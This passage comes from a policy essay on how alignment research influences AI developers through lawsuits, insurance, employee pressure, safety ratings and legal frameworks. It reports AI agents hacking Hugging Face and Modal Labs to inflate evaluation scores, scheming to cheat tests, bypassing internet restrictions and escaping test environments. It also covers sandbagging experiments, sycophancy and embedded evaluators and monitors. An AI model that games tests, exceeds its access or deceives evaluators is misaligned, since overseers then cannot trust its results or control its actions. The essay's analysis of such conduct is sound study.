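Taken literally, that sentence would let a court hold a developer negligent for ignoring a method that no laboratory uses. The EU's Code draws a similar distinction between what providers accept and the state of the art. But Hand didn't need to go so far, because some tugs did carry radios. When some companies have thought a device necessary, he wrote, "they were right, and the others too slack". A negligence claim is therefore strongest when at least one developer already uses the safer method. Once a cautious developer runs a good test for sandbagging, a reckless competitor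 that skips it takes on a legal risk. In this way, courts can reduce the advantage that reckless companies would gain under the uneven-adoption argument.

A plaintiff relying on research that no laboratory has adopted would have a harder time. The radio was cheap, fairly reliable and already on sale, whereas a new alignment method may have worked only on small research models. The captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like the evening one. A plaintiff would need similar evidence that the missing test would have changed the developer's decision. A company that had released its model despite several bad test results could argue that another would have made no difference.

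Hand still accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, and in the barge case he left open whether custom should decide if an attendant had to stay on board overnight. The two decisions don't bind state courts, which are hearing many of the suits against AI developers. But American courts generally treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive evidence.

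### What the suits allege

Most of the leading suits concern ChatGPT. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that the chatbot validated his self-destructive thoughts, and OpenAI blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable use". Published studies of how chatbots respond to suicidal users could help a court decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen such use.

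The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026, are suing OpenAI, arguing that it had the technical ability to flag dangerous conversations. They want children's access restricted until an independent party has verified that ChatGPT is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If a court ordered that, outside researchers would have to supply the tests.

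The same issue arises in suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account in June 2025 over violent content, but judged that the conversations didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. The attacker then opened a second account. The province, a school district and private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), and the province argues that OpenAI was negligent in not alerting the police. OpenAI replies that it shouldn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat, according to Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026).

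How far such a duty should extend depends partly on how well software can recognise a real threat. Suppose 100 people out of 100 million users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 people who were writing fiction, venting or joking. Reporting them all would be a heavy burden on both the company and the police. If researchers cut the false-alarm rate to a thousandth of that, the police would have only about 190 people to check, and a court could more reasonably expect the company to report them.

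State governments are mostly using consumer protection law, which usually lets them act against a misleading claim without linking it to a particular death. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). An independent study that contradicted one of the company's safety claims would be useful evidence in these suits, and also under California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

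Some of the states' allegations concern problems that alignment researchers study. The states criticise ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. By 2023, researchers, some of them at Anthropic, had published evidence that training a model on people's ratings can encourage this. The states also complain of agents that act deceptively or commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. But according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states support the complaint about agents with OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Their broader case also draws on whistleblowers.

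### Suits to stop development

Some plaintiffs want an injunction, a court order that can stop a company before it causes harm. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the eight states are asking for one that would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. If a judge agreed, someone would have to decide what evidence of alignment was good enough. Researchers have no agreed test for alignment, so the order could amount to a ban on developing these models.

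On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one. They allege in their complaint that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*).

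That allegation would be awkward in a negligence case, because the plaintiffs could not point to a safer method that the companies should have used. The only precaution left would be not to build the system, and B would include all the profit and public benefit the companies gave up. The non-profits instead argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law, partly by creating a public nuisance. They also cite a California law that bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that a system caused the harm autonomously (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Without such a law, a developer might try to use its model's misalignment as a defense.

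The evidence described in news reports is mainly company leaders' warnings and recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Alignment research may have contributed indirectly, since it partly shaped those leaders' views. But a judge would treat a leader's warning as an admission by the defendant, which a lawyer has good reason to prefer to a disputed paper.

### What courts have decided, and whether products changed

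One of the most useful rulings came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her 14-year-old son's suicide go ahead against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

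OpenAI disputes that reasoning in the suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It told the court that ChatGPT can't be a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information it provided (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If OpenAI wins on the product question, evidence of a safer design will be less useful to these plaintiffs, though they could still use it to support a negligence claim.

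In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December that most of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT must become public. She allowed OpenAI to hide only practical instructions for making weapons and one person's name. The order doesn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent. But lawsuits can supply evidence for research as well as use its findings, and this order will give researchers a rare record of how a chatbot responded to someone who went on to kill.

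No court is known to have relied on alignment research to find an AI developer at fault. Florida's request for an order stopping OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight was still pending in November. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, Wan Bowen, a woman with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after allegedly following ChatGPT's advice to stop taking her medicine, and no court had yet ruled on her parents' claims against OpenAI.

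The best evidence that a suit changed ChatGPT is the timing of its parental controls, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. The suit probably hastened them, but the company was also facing bad publicity and a federal inquiry into chatbots and children. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in Wan's case, from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than eight months before her parents sued. Their suit therefore can't have been the reason, and nothing public shows that an earlier suit was.

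Parental controls are also a change to the product around the model. They let a parent restrict a teenager's account but don't make the model less likely to encourage suicide. A court could press a developer to change how it trains a model, but only if the plaintiff could show that a better training method existed and would have prevented the death.

### How an insurer could pass research on

A company's liability insurer pays damages on its behalf, so it has a financial reason to care about findings the company would rather ignore. It could act on a new paper about sandbagging in several ways:

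- It could charge a developer less for running the test in the paper.
- It could make the test a condition of cover, so that a developer that skipped it would have to pay any damages itself.
- It could exclude harms that the paper shows nobody can yet prevent.
- It could have its own specialists run the test before selling a policy.

Insurers of steam boilers have sent engineers to inspect the boilers since the nineteenth century. Some AI insurers have started to do something similar. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, they often simulate how frequently a model makes mistakes before setting the terms, which amounts to an audit. The insurer can choose the tests, whereas an Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a developer ran the tests in its own framework.

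Insurance could also help enforce voluntary promises. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors after someone reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement. The directors would then have a strong reason to read the report, because they might have to pay damages themselves.

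### AI policies and exclusions

Few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up whose co-founder Rune Kvist once worked at Anthropic, has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Testudo, another start-up with links to Lloyd's, insures AI risks. Its chief executive says that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

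The premiums on such small policies can't change a developer's behaviour much. The table uses the same figures as the negligence example and assumes the policy pays out in full after an attack.

| Amount of cover | Expected payout if P is 0.01% | Expected payout if P is 0.1% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| $10 billion | $1 million | $10 million | $9 million |
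| $50 billion | $5 million | $50 million | $45 million |

The finding justifies raising the price of Munich Re's largest policy by about $45,000, which gives a developer no reason to spend $20 million on a safeguard. Even at the higher probability, the finding could justify a discount larger than the safeguard's cost only on a policy of more than $20 billion. A small policy's conditions could still have some influence on a developer that wanted the policy to reassure investors, but the developer could also go without it.

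Developers also have ordinary business insurance, much of it written before generative AI existed. Aon, an insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that such wording could lead to disputed claims. An insurer also won't ask for safeguards against a risk it doesn't know it covers.

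Some insurers are responding by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability coverage for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation when generative AI causes them. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that more insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use the forms, but neither the insurance lawyer nor the Verisk executive in the article knew how many would use them. An insurer's filing doesn't show that it plans to apply the exclusions. AIG, for example, has the option to use them because it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically.

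A blanket exclusion gives a developer no reason to adopt a particular safety method, because it removes cover from companies with excellent safety tests as well as those with no tests. But it leaves the developer to pay its own damages, which may make it more careful than an insured company whose premium doesn't depend on its conduct. Narrower exclusions could be more useful. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* expects that some insurance policies may exclude losses from breaches of AI governance policies. Such a clause could penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, though it would also encourage the developer to promise less.

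Brokers dislike the exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to use other insurers. Marsh's chief executive warns of confusion among customers in Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they have an interest in keeping AI insurable. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, argues that without them some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. The lawyer Jergler interviewed thinks that other insurers will take the opportunity to cover AI at a higher price, which would give safety research more influence than policies that exclude AI or don't mention it.

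### Scarce data and self-insurance

AI insurers have few past losses to use in setting prices, while motor insurers have millions of past accidents. Each new AI model may also behave differently from the last. AI insurers can't spread the risk as easily either, because one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day.

Insurers can partly replace missing data with tests and simulations, as they do for rare hurricanes. This makes alignment research more valuable to them, since they would have to learn from researchers which failures to simulate. But an AI model, unlike a hurricane, may detect that it is being tested. It could then look safer than it is, and the insurer would charge too little and require too few safeguards.

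The largest developers can also insure themselves by keeping enough money to pay for losses. Lawsuits still give such a company a reason to take precautions, because it expects to pay every claim itself. But alignment research no longer reaches it through an insurer, because no outsider sets conditions or examines the model. A law requiring developers to buy liability insurance would restore that route if enough insurers were willing to sell it.

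### Harms that nobody could pay for

Liability deters least when the harm is greatest. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and a developer that went bankrupt after a smaller catastrophe would leave most victims without compensation. Athrappully reports that Anthropic, in a filing with American financial regulators on 10 November 2026, warned that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

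The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a developer causes a limited accident in a way that could have caused a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages (money beyond what compensates the victim) to reflect the larger danger.

In the earlier example, the expected harm is $50 million but the developer's expected liability is $10 million, a gap of $40 million. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $100 million. To close the gap, a court would have to add $4 billion in punitive damages in the smaller case, because 1% of $4 billion is $40 million. The developer could pay that, so the $20 million safeguard would become worth buying.

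The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and the award under this plan would be 40 times the compensation. The court hearing the case would also need a credible estimate of a catastrophe that hadn't happened. Safety researchers are the obvious people to provide one, but their estimates differ widely. Weil's broader proposal therefore includes compulsory insurance. A legislature could also change the rules on damages, though not the constitutional limits.

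Some people in the industry want the US government to pay for losses above a certain size. Congress created a similar scheme for nuclear power in 1957, and operators now have to buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. An AI scheme could make safety tests a condition of government cover. Without conditions, it would pay for disasters but give developers no more reason to prevent them.

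### The incentive not to look

If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that a future plaintiff could use. Its lawyers might therefore advise against running the test or writing down the results. The eight states' use of OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack will have shown other companies that disclosure carries legal risk.

Negligence law reduces this incentive because courts consider what a company should have known as well as what it did know. If a university group publishes a method for detecting sabotage by AI agents, a developer that refuses to try it can't safely plead ignorance. Outside research is therefore most useful in court when the company has avoided doing its own. This argument works best for models that outsiders can test. When a company uses an unreleased model internally, it may be the only one able to discover the danger, and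 a plaintiff might never learn that a test was possible.

Lawmakers could encourage testing by barring plaintiffs from using the results in court, but plaintiffs would then lose some of their best evidence. A broader liability shield would protect developers from some suits. Congress had not settled the question by the autumn of 2026. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and the industry oppose a shield because they think the threat of liability makes developers manage risks properly.

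## Pressure from employees and the public

Employees and voters can pressure a developer without a law or contract, and before its model has hurt anyone. Employees are part of the company, but most don't make its final decisions, so research can reach the people who do as a demand from their staff.

### Why developers listen to their staff

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and competitors want to hire them. If five senior engineers leave over a safety dispute, their employer loses months of work and a rival gains their experience. Staff also know about failed tests and near misses that outsiders never hear of, so the public tends to take a warning from one of them seriously. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks safety concerns went mainstream after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and tweeted about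 it.

Unhappy employees need something specific to ask for, because a chief executive can agree to "take safety seriously" without changing anything. Research can give them evidence to cite, such as a study showing that the company's main test misses sandbagging, or a concrete request, such as running a better test before every launch.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this route when he explained his research group's plans. He hoped that concrete, well-justified advice from outside could become a clear indicator of best practice. Laboratories that wanted to look responsible to their employees, funders, civil society or competitors would then follow it. He also expected to advise people who were already pressing laboratories on what to ask for. Under such pressure, a developer could adopt a method without thinking it useful. But it could also adopt the method's name and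 leave out the demanding part, and few employees outside the safety team would notice.

### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Its agents had also hacked another company, Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

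On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. An unofficial copy of that day's signatures lists 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Fortune (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

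On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the attacks by Claude. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 26 August METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Politicians also used the incidents. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws mentioned agents that schemed to cheat tests and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, New York State Assembly, 2026).

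On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Later that month, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed internet restrictions during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

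### What moved the companies

The incidents probably caused OpenAI's pauses. Altman blamed the breach for the first pause, and a company whose agents have just attacked two other companies has good reason to stop training even if none of its staff complain.

Research had more effect on how people understood the incidents. METR's investigation described how the agents behaved, and Amodei linked to it when he wrote that they had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them. He argued that a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could cause catastrophic damage. That argument depends on evidence about what the agents were pursuing, which is a question for alignment research. The news of the escape alone would mainly have been an argument for more secure test environments.

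The origin of the idea of embedded evaluators is less clear. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) links to Apollo's argument that outside testing is meaningful only with embedded evaluators. Anthropic had also worked with METR on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so it might have offered closer access anyway.

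The letter's contribution is the hardest to establish. Its signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so it was not simply staff confronting their bosses. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. The signatories addressed their request to the US government, whereas the September pledges were about what outsiders could see inside the companies. Still, Amodei took the phrase in his title from the letter, and each company's leaders learned from it that senior people at rival laboratories shared their concern. That may have made proposing a slowdown less risky.

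Other explanations are possible. Amodei also said he wrote the essay because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a reason unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the essay followed the departure of researchers who had warned of existential threats. Alberto reports that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, which could reflect either pressure from staff or alarm among managers.

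Dated internal documents could distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic was already negotiating employee-like access with METR in June, neither the attack nor the letter can have started the talks. If managers drafted the pledge in early August and cited the letter, its signatories would deserve more credit. Comparing companies could also help. If Google and Meta, whose staff also signed the letter, had offered evaluators as much access without a comparable incident, the letter would look more important.

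Some of these documents may become public. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state could use the suit to obtain internal messages about how OpenAI responded.

### How far the companies have kept their pledges

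Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

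Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator is harder to defend. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

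OpenAI's programme began on 16 November, when the company announced it in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI chose four organisations and gave each a separate task. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the details of its pilot.

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
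|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and whether monitors catch it | METR sets priorities within the run OpenAI selected |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
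| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Alignment researchers study all of these questions, and Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on some of them. Their joint research found, for example, that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what the user asked for. Apollo's team will now be able to look for similar problems in unreleased models and training data, which it could not do from published papers.

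But the assessors have less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees properly and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance.

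Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo's readers should therefore know more about what is missing than readers of METR's GPT-5 report did.

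OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but rightly concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI tied the programme to its promises under the White House accord, which are weaker than that pledge. By early December Anthropic had begun to do what it promised, while OpenAI had provided real but narrower access. Critics could identify the gap because Altman had used a fairly specific phrase, "employee-like access". If evaluators published a standard specifying, for instance, which messages and meetings that phrase covers, the next company would find it harder to offer less under the same name.

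### Protection for people who report concerns

In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. The company told CNBC that they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes Balesni and Korbak's account, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the firings could weaken embedded evaluations whatever the reason for them, because employees tell evaluators where to look.

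Employees had asked for stronger protection two years earlier. In a 2024 letter reported by Time, staff of leading AI companies argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that barred criticism, create an anonymous way to raise concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public about risks.

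California's SB 53 meets part of that request. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer broke the act or that its activities, even if legal, pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

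A published study could help an employee show reasonable cause. If an engineer learns that her company cleared a model with a test that a study has shown to be useless against sandbagging, she can cite the study as evidence for her concern. But SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people she can safely tell, and it leaves out colleagues whose jobs have nothing to do with safety.

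Federal law mostly helps employees who report something already illegal, such as misleading investors. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a seat in Congress in November, has included AI whistleblower protections in his federal proposals, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The EU's AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool for anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose AI, including contractors. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), they can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving a name. The Office's ordinary complaints tool requires a name and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its provider through a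 third channel, also under their own names.

Employees could therefore use the anonymous tool to give the AI Office evidence about whether a company's tests meet the Code's state-of-the-art requirement. For example, an employee could name a better method and explain why managers rejected it. But if only four people saw a test result, the company may still be able to guess who reported it.

### The AI Safety Index

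The public has less leverage over developers than employees do. A developer loses very little revenue when one subscriber cancels, and few customers can judge a safety test. Collectively, however, customers can take their business elsewhere, damage a company's reputation and vote for politicians who promise regulation. They can cite safety ratings without reading the research behind them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known example. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of reviewers grade companies from A to F. The July 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and those for two of the areas.

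| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

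No company scored above D+ on existential safety, the category closest to alignment research, which includes plans for keeping very capable AI under control. The best grades were for sharing information, where Anthropic received a B+. The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

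eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the index's grades combine technical risk assessment with matters such as governance and transparency. The grades don't measure how safely a particular model behaves, and a company could raise its grade by publishing a document it already had.

The institute has also measured companies against the EU's Code. In the previous edition, it judged that their practices fell short of the rigour that standards such as the Code envisage. The Code can therefore affect the reputation of companies that never signed it, including Chinese ones. Signing it evidently doesn't guarantee a good grade, since Mistral, a European signatory, came last.

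No company is known to have changed a practice because of the index. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions, but no public evidence links its improvement to the earlier grade. To show influence, the institute would need an example such as a company publishing a missing policy soon after losing marks for it and giving the grade as its reason. OpenAI's overall grade fell slightly in July, and the programme it announced in November should help its grade in a future edition, but the Hugging Face attack is a much more likely reason for the programme than the lower grade.

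### What voters objected to

AI was one of the issues in the elections of 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as covering both AI and data centres. Under either description, the combined 56% doesn't measure how many people voted with AI safety in mind. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more to voters.

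Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. One of the approved measures was an outright ban in Ohio. In an August survey by its writers, 1,000 American adults were asked to explain their views in their own words. The environment was mentioned by 28%, quality of life by 15% and utility bills by 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale.

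Only that last group's concerns come close to those of alignment researchers. A council that limits a data centre's noise or water use does not affect whether the models inside it deceive people, and neither these limits nor a construction ban would require a company to test its models better. A ban might slow training if it made computing power scarce, but it would slow cautious and reckless companies alike, and a developer could build in another state.

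Opposition to data centres overlaps somewhat with concern about AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters tend to oppose a data centre in their community. A politician who wins votes by opposing data centres may therefore also see an advantage in supporting safety rules.

It is harder to say whether anyone lost a seat for being friendly to AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts 13 AI "boosters" among the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published. But Republicans generally favoured data centres more than Democrats did, and they did badly across the country, so many of the 13 might have lost anyway. The August survey gives somewhat better evidence, since it found that opponents of data centres were more likely to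 support Democrats even after adjusting for party and ideology, but it can't show whether their opposition to data centres or their support for Democrats came first.

Newsweek found that the average positions of Republican and Democratic lawmakers on safety were close. This agreement may help researchers more than the data centre vote, because a safety bill needs both a majority and a president's signature. In November a group of House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and explain AI incidents to Congress. Its members could put a research finding into a bill. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus intends to draw on its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community when it investigates an incident, so researchers at universities and non-profits would have to make sure it hears from them too.

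## Four lines of research followed from paper to requirement

Frontier safety frameworks and tests for deception became requirements through these routes within about two years. Safety cases have become requirements only in part, and theoretical work on AI agents has made little progress toward becoming one. For each, it matters both when a developer first adopted the idea and when an outsider first required it, because a requirement adds little if every developer already meets it.

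### Frontier safety frameworks

The idea behind these frameworks came from outside the companies. In 2023 Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit that later became METR, were developing what they called a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a developer would state in advance which capabilities its safeguards could handle, test for them, and stop if a model went further. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It described its commitments in the policy as "in the spirit of" Christiano and ARC Evals' framework, and in the announcement it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework (Anthropic, 2023).

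This adoption was voluntary. A week later, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR predicted that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks and described the policies as a testbed for later rules. Regulators could borrow procedures that companies had already tried and hire the people who had run them.

METR also foresaw the problem of uneven adoption. It suggested that a policy could let a cautious developer continue its work when others would not stop, provided the developer told its staff, its board and the authorities that this work was no longer safe. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception of this kind, for an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened it.

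Officials took up the idea within weeks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, lists nine practices for AI companies and puts "responsible capability scaling" first. Many leading companies had promised six of the other practices in July, before any developer had a scaling policy.

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. Nobody could enforce these promises. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced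 a framework by November 2025, more than half of them during that year.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Most of the others announced theirs in the year of the deadline or later, which suggests that the governments' request spread the practice. But in March 2026 GovAI still counted only 12 companies with frameworks, so at least four of the 16 original signatories had not published one.

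The frameworks then became part of the law. The EU's Code, published in July 2025, made a framework part of the standard way to comply with the AI Act, and California's SB 53 required one from January 2026. China has not made frameworks part of its law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese rules already require assessments before release, but mostly for harmful content and security. It recommends that regulators also require frameworks for catastrophic risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework that Chinese developers could adopt voluntarily.

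### Deception in tests

The best-known sandbagging experiments are in *AI Sandbagging* (2024), by van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues. The team first instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and normally on everything else. Both models' scores fell on questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks but held up on general tests.

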